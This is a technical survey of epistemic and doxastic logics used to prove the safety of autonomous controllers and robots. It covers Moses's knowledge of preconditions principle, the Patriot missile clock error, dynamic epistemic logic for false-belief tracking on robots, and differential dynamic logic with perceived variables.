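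| Problem | Goals | States | Time with one pass | Time testing subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 5 | 373,920 | 5 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Formulas with nested "until" | 10 | 60,466,176 | 9 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Formulas with nested "next" | 7 | 105,413,504 | 10 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Robot navigation | 17 | 100,663,296 | 17 minutes | 47 minutes |

Ranking the goals, as Rakow does, makes them easier to handle. Seventeen goals have 131,072 subsets, but a strict ranking leaves only 17 levels to test. The method of Weinhuber and colleagues is more useful when the designer has not settled on a ranking and wants to see which goals conflict.

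No single program yet does everything Rakow's algorithm requires. Alon and colleagues handle hidden information, but only one formula at a time. Weinhuber and colleagues and Cao and colleagues handle several goals, but assume that the agent sees the full state. None of them requires the strategy to choose from a fixed set of beliefs. Rakow reports no implementation, so the running time of the complete algorithm is unknown even for the two-car grid.

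Two cars, each with 100 possible positions and 100 possible speeds, already have a hundred million combined states, and a third car raises the number to a trillion. This method therefore suits coarse models early in the design, while a controller for continuous motion needs a different kind of proof.

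## Deciding when belief is enough to act and when knowledge is needed

The controllers described so far act on beliefs, some of which are false. To guarantee that a car never turns into an occupied lane, a designer has to decide how reliable the belief behind each turn must be. The strictest answer comes from research on networks of computers, which also have to act on partial information.

### The knowledge of preconditions principle

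Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, gives the example of a cash machine that must pay only customers whose accounts are in credit. If the machine loses its connection to the bank, it must refuse even a customer with plenty of money, because it cannot distinguish that customer from one with an empty account. If it paid the first, it would also pay the second. The bank's rule mentions only the account, but to obey it, the machine must pay only when it *knows* that the account is in credit.

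Moses's knowledge of preconditions principle generalises this. If a condition must hold whenever an agent performs an action, the agent must know that the condition holds when it acts. The exact version needs five definitions:

- A *run* is one complete history, and a *system* is the set of all runs that could happen. A *point* is a moment in a run.
- An agent's *local state* at a point is all the information it can use to choose an action, such as its sensor readings and memory.
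- The agent *knows* ψ at a point if ψ is true at every point of the system where the agent has the same local state.
- ψ is a *necessary condition* for an action if ψ is true at every point where the agent performs the action.
- An action is *conscious* if the local state alone determines whether the agent performs it.

The theorem states that if ψ is a necessary condition for a conscious action, then knowing ψ is also a necessary condition for it.

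To prove this by contradiction, suppose the agent acts at some point without knowing ψ. By the definition of knowledge, there is another point where the agent has the same local state and ψ is false. The action is conscious, so the agent performs it there too. This contradicts the assumption that ψ is a necessary condition for the action.

"Conscious" has no psychological meaning here. Moses applies the definition of knowledge even to a light switch. In the "off" position, the switch knows that the lamp is dark. In the "on" position, it knows that the lamp is lit, but only if the system contains no run with a burnt-out lamp. Adding one more possible fault to the model can remove this S5 knowledge.

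In the turning-car example, let ψ be "the path is clear", meaning that no other car will be on the crossing tile at the same time. Suppose the controller turns exactly when it believes ψ. Whenever that belief is false, the car turns into an occupied lane. So if every run of the model is safe, the belief must be true at every point where the car turns. If the controller also applies other tests before turning, a false belief does not always lead to an unsafe run, because one of those tests may stop the car.

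The theorem concerns what an agent's local state guarantees, which can differ from what the agent believes. Under the engineer's rule, the car with swapped colours turns when it believes that a slow blue car is coming. In the model, it holds that belief at the junction only when the other car is actually fast. The car therefore knows, in Moses's sense, that the path is clear, even though it believes that it is about to crash.

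*Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) points out that a condition about the facts can look identical to one about the robot's estimate, because they differ only in how the designer connects the symbols to the robot's data. If "clear" refers to the estimate, the car always knows whether the path is clear in that sense, and the theorem gives no protection.

Moses's theorem does not cover a controller that chooses at random, or an asynchronous system, where an agent's local state does not determine when it gets to act. Moses notes that variants of the theorem apply to such systems.

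### Requirements that allow some failures

A designer may accept a small probability of failure instead of demanding safety in every run. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) works out what an agent must then believe.

In their example, Alice and Bob should fire at the same moment. When Alice is instructed to fire, she sends Bob two messages, each with a 0.1 probability of getting lost. Bob will fire if at least one arrives. He replies "yes" or "no" to tell her whether he will fire, and his reply has the same probability of getting lost. Alice then fires regardless of what she hears. The requirement is that when Alice fires, Bob fires too with a probability of at least 0.95. The actual probability is 0.99, because Bob misses both messages with probability 0.01.

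| What Alice receives | Probability | Her degree of belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

Alice's average degree of belief is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, which equals the probability of success. Zamir and Moses proved that average belief and the probability of success are equal whenever the condition and the action meet an independence requirement, which they do if the agent's local state determines the action. The probabilistic version of the principle requires a high enough average degree of belief instead of knowledge every time the agent acts.

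An agent that succeeds often enough on average can still make very bad decisions. When Alice receives "no", she fires even though she is certain that Bob will not. If she held back in that case, the probability of success would rise to about 0.999. Similarly, a car could meet a target of 99% safe turns while making a few turns it was certain would end in a crash. A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum degree of belief for every turn. Zamir and Moses showed that, under the same independence requirement, an agent that acts only when its degree of belief is at least *p* succeeds with probability at least *p*.

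A demanding target also requires the agent to have strong beliefs most of the times it acts. If the probability of success is at least 1 − ε², the agent's degree of belief must be at least 1 − ε in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the cases where it acts. For a target of 0.99, that means a degree of belief of at least 0.9 at least 90% of the time. If at most one turn in a million may be unsafe, the car's degree of belief that the turn is safe must be at least 0.999 on at least 99.9% of its turns.

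These degrees of belief are the probabilities that a correct model assigns, given the agent's local state. The theorem guarantees nothing about a probability that a car computes from a wrong model, such as one that treats a faulty sensor's repeated errors as independent.

### When a robot knows that it can stop

Brafman, Latombe and Shoham (1993), in *Towards knowledge-level analysis of motion planning*, applied the logic of knowledge to a robot that moves and senses inaccurately and has to decide when to stop. The robot stops when its information passes a test, called a termination condition. The test is *sound* if the robot stops only inside the goal, and *complete* if the robot always stops eventually. They gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a sound and complete test to exist for a class of simple motion plans. With Moses, they then characterised the best sound tests in *Knowledge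 as a Tool in Motion Planning and Uncertainty* (1994).

*The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2016) uses a small example of this kind. A robot starts at position 0 on a track that ends at position 10. Each time it tries to move, it either advances one position or stays in place, though it cannot stay in place forever. Its position sensor is never wrong by more than 1. In the paper, the robot has to stop at position 2 or beyond, but restricting the goal to positions 2, 3 and 4 shows more of the difficulty.

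| The robot stops on a reading of | Where it can stop | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1, 2 or 3 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 2, 3 or 4, or never | Yes | No |
| 3 or 4 | 2, 3, 4 or 5, or never | No | No |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 2, 3 or 4 | Yes | Yes |

Adding 4 to the list makes the test unsound, but adding 5 as well makes it sound again, because what the robot knows depends on the program it is running. Taken alone, a reading of 4 means that the robot is at position 3, 4 or 5. But a robot that stops on readings of 3, 4 and 5 can never get past position 4, because every reading it can receive there makes it stop. For that robot, a reading of 4 means that it is at 3 or 4, and a reading of 5 means that it is at 4.

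This makes an instruction such as "stop exactly when you know that you are in the goal" ambiguous. The program that stops on readings of 3, 4 and 5 satisfies it, but so does the one that stops only on 3. A robot running the second program may already have passed the goal when it gets a reading of 4 or 5, so it does not know that it is inside, and the instruction does not require it to stop. The 1994 paper presents motion planning as a natural source of such instructions, which have no single standard implementation. An engineer who specified only the instruction could end up with a robot that runs to the end of the track.

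No program works if the goal is too narrow. Suppose the goal is only positions 2 and 3. The robot could read 2 many times in a row while stuck at position 1, because its moves can keep failing. It could get the same readings while moving from 1 to 2 to 3. At every step it might still be at 1, so a sound test cannot stop it, even at 3, where its next move may take it past the goal. Remembering earlier readings doesn't help, because the whole sequence is the same in both cases. On this track, if the sensor can err by *e* positions, the goal has to contain at least 2*e* + 1 positions. The designer needs a wide enough goal, a better sensor or more predictable motion.

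*Strategically knowing how* (2017) makes similar demands in a logic of know-how, where an agent needs a plan that it knows will always finish and achieve the goal.

Engineers often use inexact tests of knowledge. With the wider goal of position 2 or beyond, a robot that stops on readings of 4 or more is using a sound test, because it always stops inside the goal. The test is incomplete because it ignores a reading of 3, which would already have been enough. Exact tests can take a great deal of computation, and the computer scientist Kai Engelhardt argues that sound but incomplete ones may often be sufficient in practice. Huang and van der Meyden point out that a test that never passes is also sound, so they look for tests that come as close to the exact one as a program can efficiently compute.

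The full example has a second robot, which approaches from position 10 and moves only while it knows that its next step cannot cause a collision. It stops at 5, 6 or 7. The second robot stands still when it lacks knowledge, but the first keeps moving. If the first robot had no working sensor, it would never stop, and it could hit the second even if the second never moved. An engineer therefore also has to check that what a machine does without the required knowledge is safe.

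### Acting on data the system trusts

A strict requirement that agents know a fact before acting on it can rule out action altogether. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) considers asynchronous networks in which some agents may malfunction in arbitrary ways. An agent in such a network can never know that even a simple event has happened, but it can sometimes know that, if it is working correctly, the event happened. *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (2023) treats this conditional knowledge as belief, B*φ* = K(correct → *φ*). Such a belief can be false only if the agent is faulty.

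In *The Logic of Doxastic Strategies*, Jiang and Naumov (2024) attach the condition to data instead of agents. Their example is the American Patriot missile system, which failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile approaching Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991. The Scud hit a barracks, killing 28 American soldiers and wounding nearly 100.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second since the system started. To convert the count into seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1, which a 24-bit register cannot store exactly. Each tick added an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After more than 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error reached about 0.34 seconds, long enough for a Scud to travel over 500 metres.

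The radar's position and velocity readings were correct, so the Patriot was right to believe that it could intercept the Scud. To choose a launch direction, it also needed the time, but its clock was wrong, so it falsely believed that a particular launch would work.

Jiang and Naumov use two operators to separate these beliefs. *X* is a set of data, *T* is the set of data that the system trusts, and *C* is a group of agents who act together:

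- Bₓᵀ*φ*, "given trust in *T*, the data *X* support the belief that *φ*", is true if *φ* holds in every state where *X* has its present values and everything in *T* is trustworthy.
- [*C*]ₓᵀ*φ*, "given trust in *T*, the data *X* support a strategy for *C* to achieve *φ*", is true if some joint action by *C* leads to *φ* from all of those states, whatever everyone else does, provided *T* is still trustworthy afterwards.

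In Jiang and Naumov's model of the Patriot, only one state both matches the data and has a trustworthy clock. One available launch destroys the Scud in that state, so the Patriot has a doxastic strategy, even though the same launch fails in the actual state. Rakow uses "doxastic strategy" for any rule that responds to beliefs, but Jiang and Naumov require the system to believe that the strategy will succeed.

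Their logic has nine axioms, of which these five say most about trust and strategy:

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Bₓᵀ*φ* → *φ*, if *T* is empty | A belief that relies on no trust is true |
| Trust | Bₓᵀ(Bₓᵀ*φ* → *φ*) | A system that trusts *T* believes that its beliefs based on *T* are true |
| Strategic introspection | [*C*]ₓᵀ*φ* ↔ Bₓᵀ[*C*]ₓᵀ*φ* | The data support a strategy exactly when they support the belief that the data do so |
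| Monotonicity | If *X*, *T* or *C* grows, every existing belief and strategy remains | More data, more trust or more partners never removes a belief or a strategy |
| Cooperation | [*C*]ₓᵀ(*φ* → *ψ*) → ([*D*]ₓᵀ*φ* → [*C* ∪ *D*]ₓᵀ*ψ*) | Two groups with no members in common can combine their strategies |

The other four let a system draw conclusions from its beliefs, make it aware of what it does not believe, and cover outcomes that nobody can avoid.

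Jiang and Naumov proved that the logic is sound and strongly complete. Soundness means that every theorem is true in every state of every model. Strong completeness means that if a statement is true wherever a set of assumptions is true, an engineer can derive it from those assumptions using the axioms. They proved strong completeness by showing how to build a model for any consistent set of statements. An engineer can therefore use the axioms alone to work out what follows from trusting certain data, but needs other evidence that the data are trustworthy.

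Monotonicity is a safety concern because trusting more data can increase the number of actions that count as strategies for a goal, but never reduce it. In the extreme case, a system trusts two sensors that contradict each other. No state is then compatible with trusting both, so by definition the system believes every statement, and every action counts as a strategy for every goal. Unlike KD45, this logic allows contradictory beliefs, so the software has to check that the trusted data agree before it acts on them. The revised MCAS does this by comparing its two sensors. The requirement that *T* remain trustworthy after the action creates a similar problem, because an action that is certain to break a trusted sensor also counts as achieving every goal. Jiang and Naumov note that one could require trustworthiness only before the action, which solves this second problem.

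### Choosing the standard for each condition

The standards of belief and knowledge are closely related. When the goal is a plain fact such as "the Scud is destroyed", a doxastic strategy is one that is *known* to work in a smaller model that leaves out every state where the trusted data are wrong. A proof that an aircraft is safe, assuming its altimeter never errs by more than 100 feet, leaves out states in the same way. Moses's theorem leaves such assumptions implicit in the choice of runs, whereas Jiang and Naumov write them into the formula. The designer has to decide which faults the model may leave out for each action.

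When an action could kill someone and a safe alternative exists, the model should leave out very little. A car can usually wait or drive past the side street, so it should turn only if the path is clear in every run of a model that includes hidden vehicles, speeding drivers and plausible sensor faults. Like the cash machine, it will sometimes refuse to act when acting would have been fine. If that makes the car useless, the designer can instead set a maximum probability of failure and require a minimum degree of belief for every turn.

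The Patriot had no safe alternative, because holding fire would have let the Scud through. Launching on trusted data is reasonable in that position, even if the launch may fail. Belief is also enough for actions that the machine can undo or that do little harm if the belief is wrong, such as slowing down to get a better view.

A single action can require knowledge of some conditions and only belief in others. Before a car turns into a side street, it should know that the path is clear, but it need only believe that the street leads to its destination. A missile battery can launch on the belief that it will hit its target, but it needs much stronger grounds to rule out that the target is an airliner.

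Designers can also replace trust with a limit the machine can check. The Patriot's clock error grew steadily after the system started. Eight hours after a restart, it would have been about 0.03 seconds, in which time the Scud would have flown roughly 40 metres. If the model had included the drift and a limit on the hours since the last restart, the Patriot would have known the time to within a fixed error, and a clock that had run for 100 hours would have failed the check.

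## Planning with what people and other robots believe

A car doesn't need to work out whether other drivers have seen it if it turns only when the gap is long enough even for a driver who hasn't. Rakow's framework can therefore leave out beliefs about beliefs. Such cautious assumptions are harder to find when a robot shares a task with people. *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (Belardinelli and Bolander, 2023) describes a rescue team in which a doctor is treating an injured person when fire breaks out. The assisting robot detects the fire, but the doctor is too absorbed to notice it. The robot is right about the fire, but what it should do next also depends on what the doctor believes.

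A safety case needs to include beliefs about beliefs when the outcome depends on what someone else will do and no single cautious assumption about that person is good enough. For a single fire, the robot could just shout a warning every time. That rule works less well as the number of hazards grows, because people stop listening to a robot that announces everything. It also doesn't help when the robot's own plan relies on the doctor, for example on her moving the patient out of its way.

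To simplify its reasoning, a robot might assume that people believe whatever it believes: Bᵣ*φ* → BᵣBₕ*φ*, for a robot *r* and a human *h*. Bolander shows in *Seeing is Believing* that an agent with this principle can never attribute a false belief to anyone. If the robot believes there is a fire, it must believe that the doctor believes so too. It cannot also believe that she believes there is no fire, because her beliefs would then be contradictory, which axiom D forbids. So it would never see a reason to warn her.

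### How an action changes several people's beliefs

Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), which d4L borrows from, gives each agent its own arrows between the same possible worlds. Anne believes that Sally believes *p* exactly when *p* is true in every world reached by following one of Anne's arrows and then one of Sally's.

An action has a model of its own, an event model, with four parts:

- **Events:** the things that may be happening.
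- **Arrows for each agent:** an arrow from event *e* to event *f* means that when *e* happens, the agent thinks *f* may be happening.
- **Preconditions:** what must be true for each event to happen.
- **Postconditions:** the facts that each event changes.

The product update, written ⊗, combines the old state with the event model to give the new state:

1. Pair each world with each event whose precondition is true there. Every such pair is a world in the new state.
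2. Give each pair the facts of its old world, changed as the event's postcondition requires.
3. Draw an agent's arrow from (*w*, *e*) to (*v*, *f*) if the agent had an arrow from *w* to *v* and has one from *e* to *f*.

Bolander applies this to a test that psychologists give to children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The psychologist then asks the child where Sally believes the marble is. Children under four generally answer "in the box". A robot that watched the whole scene can compute the right answer, which is "in the basket".

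Before the move there is one world, *w*, in which the marble is in the basket. Both Sally and Anne consider only *w* possible. The event model for Anne's move has two events:

| Event | Precondition | Postcondition | Anne thinks it may be | Sally thinks it may be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₀: Anne moves the marble (what really happens) | None | The marble is in the box, not the basket | *e*₀ | *e*₁ |
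| *e*₁: nothing happens | None | None | *e*₁ | *e*₁ |

Neither event has a precondition, so both pair with *w* and the new state has two worlds:

| World | Where the marble is | Anne considers possible | Sally considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*w*, *e*₀) (the facts) | Box | (*w*, *e*₀) | (*w*, *e*₁) |
| (*w*, *e*₁) | Basket | (*w*, *e*₁) | (*w*, *e*₁) |

In the actual world, Sally's only arrow leads to (*w*, *e*₁), where the marble is in the basket, so she falsely believes that it is there. Anne's arrow leads back to the actual world, where Sally has this false belief, so Anne believes that Sally has it. Both beliefs stay the same when Sally returns to the room, until she looks in the basket.

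Sally's ignorance is built into the event model, so the model gives the wrong result if Sally never leaves. She watches Anne move the marble but still believes it is in the basket. Bolander fixes this by making the arrows depend on the state. Sally's arrow from *e*₀ leads back to *e*₀ if "Sally sees Anne" is true, and to *e*₁ otherwise. The same description of the move then works for both stories. It also needs only two events however many people are involved, whereas a standard event model needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 for *n* people, or 513 for ten.

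Correcting a false belief is harder. Suppose the robot tells Sally that the marble is in the box. DEL usually models a truthful announcement as an event whose precondition is the statement announced. The basket world, the only one Sally considered possible, does not meet that precondition, so the event removes it. She now has no arrows, which by definition means that she believes every statement. To avoid this, the robot needs a richer logic that also ranks worlds by plausibility, so that a person can switch to a world she had thought unlikely. In the rescue example, the robot can use basic DEL to infer that the doctor is wrong, but not what she will believe after the warning.

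*Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (Bolander and Andersen, 2011) models the story differently. Sally knows that Anne might move the marble while she is out, so she returns unsure where it is. An announcement then works normally. But a robot that used this model for an unsuspecting person would wrongly expect that person to check before acting.

### Searching for a plan

Epistemic planning uses the product update to predict the results of actions. A planning problem consists of an initial state *s*₀, a finite set of actions and a goal formula, which may concern facts, beliefs or both. A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ such that the goal is true in *s*₀ ⊗ *a*₁ ⊗ … ⊗ *a*ₙ. The planner tries every available action in the initial state, then every available action in each resulting state, and so on.

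An action is available to a planning agent only if, in every world the agent considers possible, at least one of the action's events can happen. In one of Bolander and Andersen's examples, an agent wants a closed box to be empty but does not know whether it is full. The agent can empty the box only if the box is open or already empty. Because the closed box may be full, the agent must open it first. This condition builds in a form of Moses's principle, since the agent must know that an action is possible before including it in a plan.

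Some goals cannot be achieved by any plan. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals can communicate only through messengers who may be captured. Bolander (2020), in *Epistemic Planning*, notes that *n* messages are enough to reach *n* levels of "everybody knows that everybody knows …". No number of messages achieves common knowledge, which requires every level at once. Two robots with an unreliable radio link have the same problem, so they will never move together if their design requires common knowledge first.

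Bolander and Andersen proved that a computer can always tell whether a plan exists when there is only one agent. In that case, two worlds with the same facts are duplicates unless the agent can tell them apart, and the planner can merge duplicates. A finite number of facts therefore gives a finite number of states to search. With several agents, worlds with the same facts can still differ in what the agents believe about each other's beliefs, and these beliefs can nest without limit, so the number of states can be infinite.

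For several agents the problem is undecidable. The proof turns any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, into a planning problem. Each used cell of the tape becomes a world. Arrows for two agents alternate along the chain of worlds to keep the cells in order, because a single agent's arrows would connect every cell to every other and lose the order. Each step of the machine becomes an action, which can add a world when the machine uses more tape. The goal is for the machine's halting state to appear in some world. A plan exists exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts. The proof requires two agents if the goal can include common knowledge and three if it cannot. Bolander and Andersen left open the case of two agents without common knowledge.

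A planner that searches shorter plans before longer ones will find a plan if one exists, but if none exists, it may search forever. Bolander and Andersen point out that a robot would give its planner a time limit anyway. When time runs out, the robot still doesn't know whether a plan exists, and it needs a safe action it can take without a plan.

Planning becomes decidable again if no two events of the same action can happen in the same world. Each world then pairs with at most one event, so states never grow. Public announcements meet this condition, as do sensing actions and simple changes that everyone sees. Anne's secret move does not, because both of its events could happen in *w*, so one world became two. The restriction therefore excludes the kind of hidden change that makes it worthwhile for a robot to model other people's beliefs. For safety work, limiting the length of the plan,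 like the step limit for belief programs, is often more useful because it still allows hidden changes.

### From logic to robots

Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, ran the belief-tracking part on Pepper, a humanoid robot, with two external depth cameras. "Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to others. Two people moved coloured cubes between three lidded boxes and walked in and out of the room. The software turned what the cameras detected into actions, such as "A puts the red cube in box 1", and updated the state after each one.

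The robot identified the false belief in all 25 trials, which involved 50 participants who had not encountered it before. But in most trials it missed at least one action, usually because someone had moved a cube too fast for the cameras, and the experimenters asked the participant to repeat the action. The result is therefore good evidence for the logic but much weaker evidence for the robot as a whole. In a workplace, nobody would know that an action needed repeating, and one missed move would leave the robot wrong about where the cube was and what everyone believed.

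The robot also passed a harder test with three people. A leaves, then B moves the cube from box 1 to box 2 and leaves. C moves it back. A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again. A and B now both correctly believe the cube is in box 2, but each wrongly believes that the other thinks it is in box 1. The robot worked this out without task-specific programming.

The robot could use such results to decide when to speak. When a person said which cube they had come for, the robot told them where the cube was only if they did not already have the right belief about its location. The main limitation is that the robot assumes its own picture of the room is correct, so it cannot represent or recover from its own mistakes.

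Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, added planning, also on a physical robot. Their system perceives, plans and acts in a loop. It looks for implicitly coordinated plans, in which partners never agree on a plan but each can see, from their own point of view, why their next action makes sense. If a person has to fetch a tool from box 2 but believes it is in box 1, the plan has to include telling them where it is. To save work, the planner detects when different sequences of actions lead to states that nobody could tell apart, and keeps only one of those states. Bolander and colleagues benchmarked the planner against an earlier one and demonstrated the robot in collaboration scenarios.

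Partners can also disagree about which plans would work. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents’ Beliefs* (2023) extends a method in which a robot and a human watch each other and choose only actions that are still feasible. The original method failed when they lacked common knowledge of the feasible plans, so the extension represents their beliefs about each other's beliefs and lets them communicate.

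A robot can also foresee that its own actions will cause a false belief. Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024), in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*, tested a planner for this in software, without a robot. A person and a robot must sort cubes into two boxes so that cubes from different tables end up in different boxes. While the person fetches a white cube from the other table, the robot puts a red one in box 1. The planner tracks where the person would think the red cube might be: on the table, in the robot's hand or in either box. When the person returns, they can see that it is not on the table or in the robot's hand. If the boxes are opaque, the person still can't tell which box it is in, so the robot waits for a question or mentions that box 2 is empty.

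The planning time grows steeply with the number of actions the robot may take unseen:

| Cubes (opaque boxes) | Most actions the robot can take unseen | Most worlds in one state | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 4 | 14 | 3.5 hours |

Planning can take hours with Shekhar and colleagues' method. They plan in advance, so the robot would not have to wait during a task, but the long planning times still limit the method to short interactions with few objects.

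Robots that cannot communicate face a similar problem with each other. In *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo, 2025), each robot assigns a probability to every valid way of dividing the tasks and updates these probabilities as it watches the others move. It also considers how its own movements look to them, and prefers movements that make its intention clear. In practice, the robots take exaggerated curves towards their goals.

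In Python simulations with two to five robots, this method succeeded more often than methods that ignored other robots' viewpoints, both when the robots had to meet at one place and when they had to split up. The advantage grew with team size. Bramblett and colleagues also tested wheeled robots in a 4 by 5.5 metre laboratory space, where three robots met at one of two equally distant points and four robots went to four separate tasks. These were sample runs with no reported success rate, and a motion-capture system supplied the robots' positions. A mixed team of flying and ground robots was tested only in a simulator. Each robot infers the other robots' views from its own measurements, so a biased sensor would distort both its beliefs about the tasks and its beliefs about the other robots' beliefs in the same direction.

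### What people fail to notice

Dissing and Bolander's robot assumes that everyone in the room sees everything that happens there. Belardinelli and Bolander cite a warning by the logician Rineke Verbrugge that a rescue robot could endanger people by overestimating how well its human teammates reason. For example, it might assume that a colleague had noticed a hazard that she missed.

People miss a lot. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, viewers counted basketball passes in a video while a person in a gorilla costume walked through the middle of the players. About half did not notice the gorilla. People in such experiments often believe that what they did not notice did not happen.

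Belardinelli and Bolander therefore add statements of the form "agent *a* is paying attention to whether *p*". Three principles then determine the arrows in the event model:

- **Attentiveness:** someone who attends to *p* learns whether *p* is true, and learns that they were attending to it.
- **Inertia:** someone who does not attend to *p* keeps their earlier belief about it.
- **Defaulting:** this replaces inertia in a second version of the model. Someone who does not attend to *p* adopts a default belief about it, such as "there is no gorilla", though the default can also be to keep the earlier belief.

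Suppose the doctor had no opinion about fire when she started work. Under inertia she still has none, and the robot might expect her to look around before moving the patient. Under defaulting she believes there is no fire, so the robot should expect her to act as if there were none. Defaulting is the more realistic and safer assumption for a rare, unexpected hazard.

In the model, people can also be wrong about their own attention. Someone who misses the gorilla can sincerely believe that she would have seen it, so the doctor may confidently but wrongly say yes if asked whether she is watching for fire. Tracking her gaze would not be enough either, because viewers can miss the gorilla even when it crosses the part of the screen they are watching. The logic takes each person's attention as given, so the robot has to find it out by other means. A cautious designer would have the robot assume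 that a person has missed a hazard until she reacts to it.

These event models can be large. With *n* people and *k* facts revealed at once, the version with inertia has (1 + 2ⁿ)ᵏ events, which is 25 for two people and two facts but over 1.4 million for four people and five facts. Belardinelli and Bolander show how to write the models as formulas whose length grows only linearly. This makes the models practical to write down, but a program that expands the formulas into individual events still has to handle the same number of events.

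A person who notices something may also fail to work out what follows from it. DEL treats every agent as logically omniscient and lets beliefs about beliefs nest to any depth, but *Predictive Theory of Mind Models Based on Public Announcement Logic* cites experiments in which human reasoning of this kind has an upper limit, and proposes elements of a logic with such a limit. Some plans depend on the person making the right inference. In a version of the sorting task with a third, yellow cube, Shekhar and colleagues' robot can hold on to that cube until the person returns, then place it in box 1 while they watch. The person is supposed to infer that the red cube, which came from the same table, is already in the box. Missing that inference about a cube does little harm, but if the box held something dangerous, the robot should tell the person directly.

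## Proving a belief-triggered controller safe in continuous time

In Rakow's example the cars jump from tile to tile, and in dynamic epistemic logic an event changes the facts in a single step. A real aircraft passes through every altitude on its way down, and its altimeter can be wrong by any amount within some range. To prove that the aircraft never hits the ground, an engineer needs a logic that covers both continuous motion and beliefs about continuous quantities. Martins and colleagues designed dynamic doxastic differential dynamic logic (d4L) to do this. It extends differential dynamic logic (dL), which André Platzer developed for machines that move continuously while their software makes decisions at separate moments.

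### Hybrid programs

In dL, an engineer describes the software and the physics together as one hybrid program, built from seven kinds of statement:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | Sets x to the value of e |
| x := ∗ | Sets x to any real number |
| ?P | Continues if P is true and otherwise discards the run |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | Lets x change according to a differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
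| α; β | Runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Runs either α or β |
| α∗ | Runs α any number of times, including none |

Two operators then describe the possible outcomes of running a program α. [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one. In *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements*, Platzer uses [α]φ for safety and ⟨α⟩φ for reaching a goal. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares [α]φ to "always" in temporal logic, with the difference that [α]φ refers to the runs of one particular program.

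The usual safety formula is pre → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe. If the precondition holds at the start, the system is safe however often the controller acts and the physics follows. For the toy aircraft that descends at 1,000 feet per second, with altitude in thousands of feet and time in seconds, the parts are:

- **pre** and **safe:** alt > 0
- **ctrl:** (?alt > 1; v := −1) ∪ v := 1
- **plant:** t := 0; alt′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 1

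The aircraft may always climb, but it may descend only when it is above 1,000 feet. The flight phase can stop after any time up to one second, so the formula covers every moment of the flight, not just the ends of full cycles.

Because the number of cycles has no limit, nobody can check the runs one by one. The engineer looks for a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety, and holds after each cycle if it held before that cycle. For this aircraft, "alt > 0" is enough.

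### Perceived variables and beliefs

So that a rule can refer to what the aircraft perceives, d4L has two variables for each quantity: alt is the true altitude, and altₐ is the altitude as the agent *a* perceives it. A d4L model has four parts:

- *r*, the physical state, gives the value of alt.
- *W* is the set of worlds the agent considers possible.
- *V* gives the value of altₐ in each of those worlds.
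- *s* is one world singled out from *W*, so that altₐ has a definite value when it appears outside a belief in the middle of a proof.

Suppose the true altitude is 0.95 thousand feet and the three worlds in *W* have altₐ at 1.02, 1.05 and 1.08. The aircraft then falsely believes it is above 1,000 feet, written B(altₐ > 1). Flying changes only *r*, and learning changes only *W*.

Belief still means truth in every world the agent considers possible. The value of altₐ can differ between these worlds, but alt always has its true value. So B(altₐ > 1) expresses a belief, whereas B(alt > 1) is equivalent to the fact alt > 1. Designers could miss this difference because d4L's grammar accepts ?B(alt > 1) as a test. A controller that used this test would read the true altitude while appearing to consult its beliefs. *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic (d4L) for Belief-Aware Cyber Physical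 Systems*, a slide deck by d4L's developers, uses a trigger in this form before introducing perceived variables.

A designer can use formulas that mix both kinds of variable in the safety proof, but can't let the controller test them. For example, B(altₐ − alt < 0.1) means that every altitude the agent considers possible is less than 100 feet above the true altitude.

### What the agent learns

The learning operator L(γ) runs the program γ separately in each possible world, and all the outcomes together become the new set of worlds. A learned test, L(?ξ), removes the worlds where ξ is false. A learned assignment, L(altₐ := ∗), does the opposite and makes every altitude possible. An agent that reads a trusted altimeter does both in turn. It forgets its earlier beliefs about altitude, then keeps every value that the error bound allows:

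L(altₐ := ∗; ?(altₐ − alt)² ≤ ε²)

An action that the agent observes has the form α; L(α). Without L(α), the action changes the world but not the agent's beliefs, as when Anne moved the marble without Sally seeing. Differential equations and loops cannot appear inside L, so the agent learns only at discrete moments, such as each time it reads an instrument.

Dynamic epistemic logic can already describe learning, but Martins and colleagues could not use its proof rules because they list the possible outcomes one by one. An altimeter reading is compatible with uncountably many altitudes, which cannot be listed this way. The d4L rules instead rewrite the formulas that describe the agent's beliefs.

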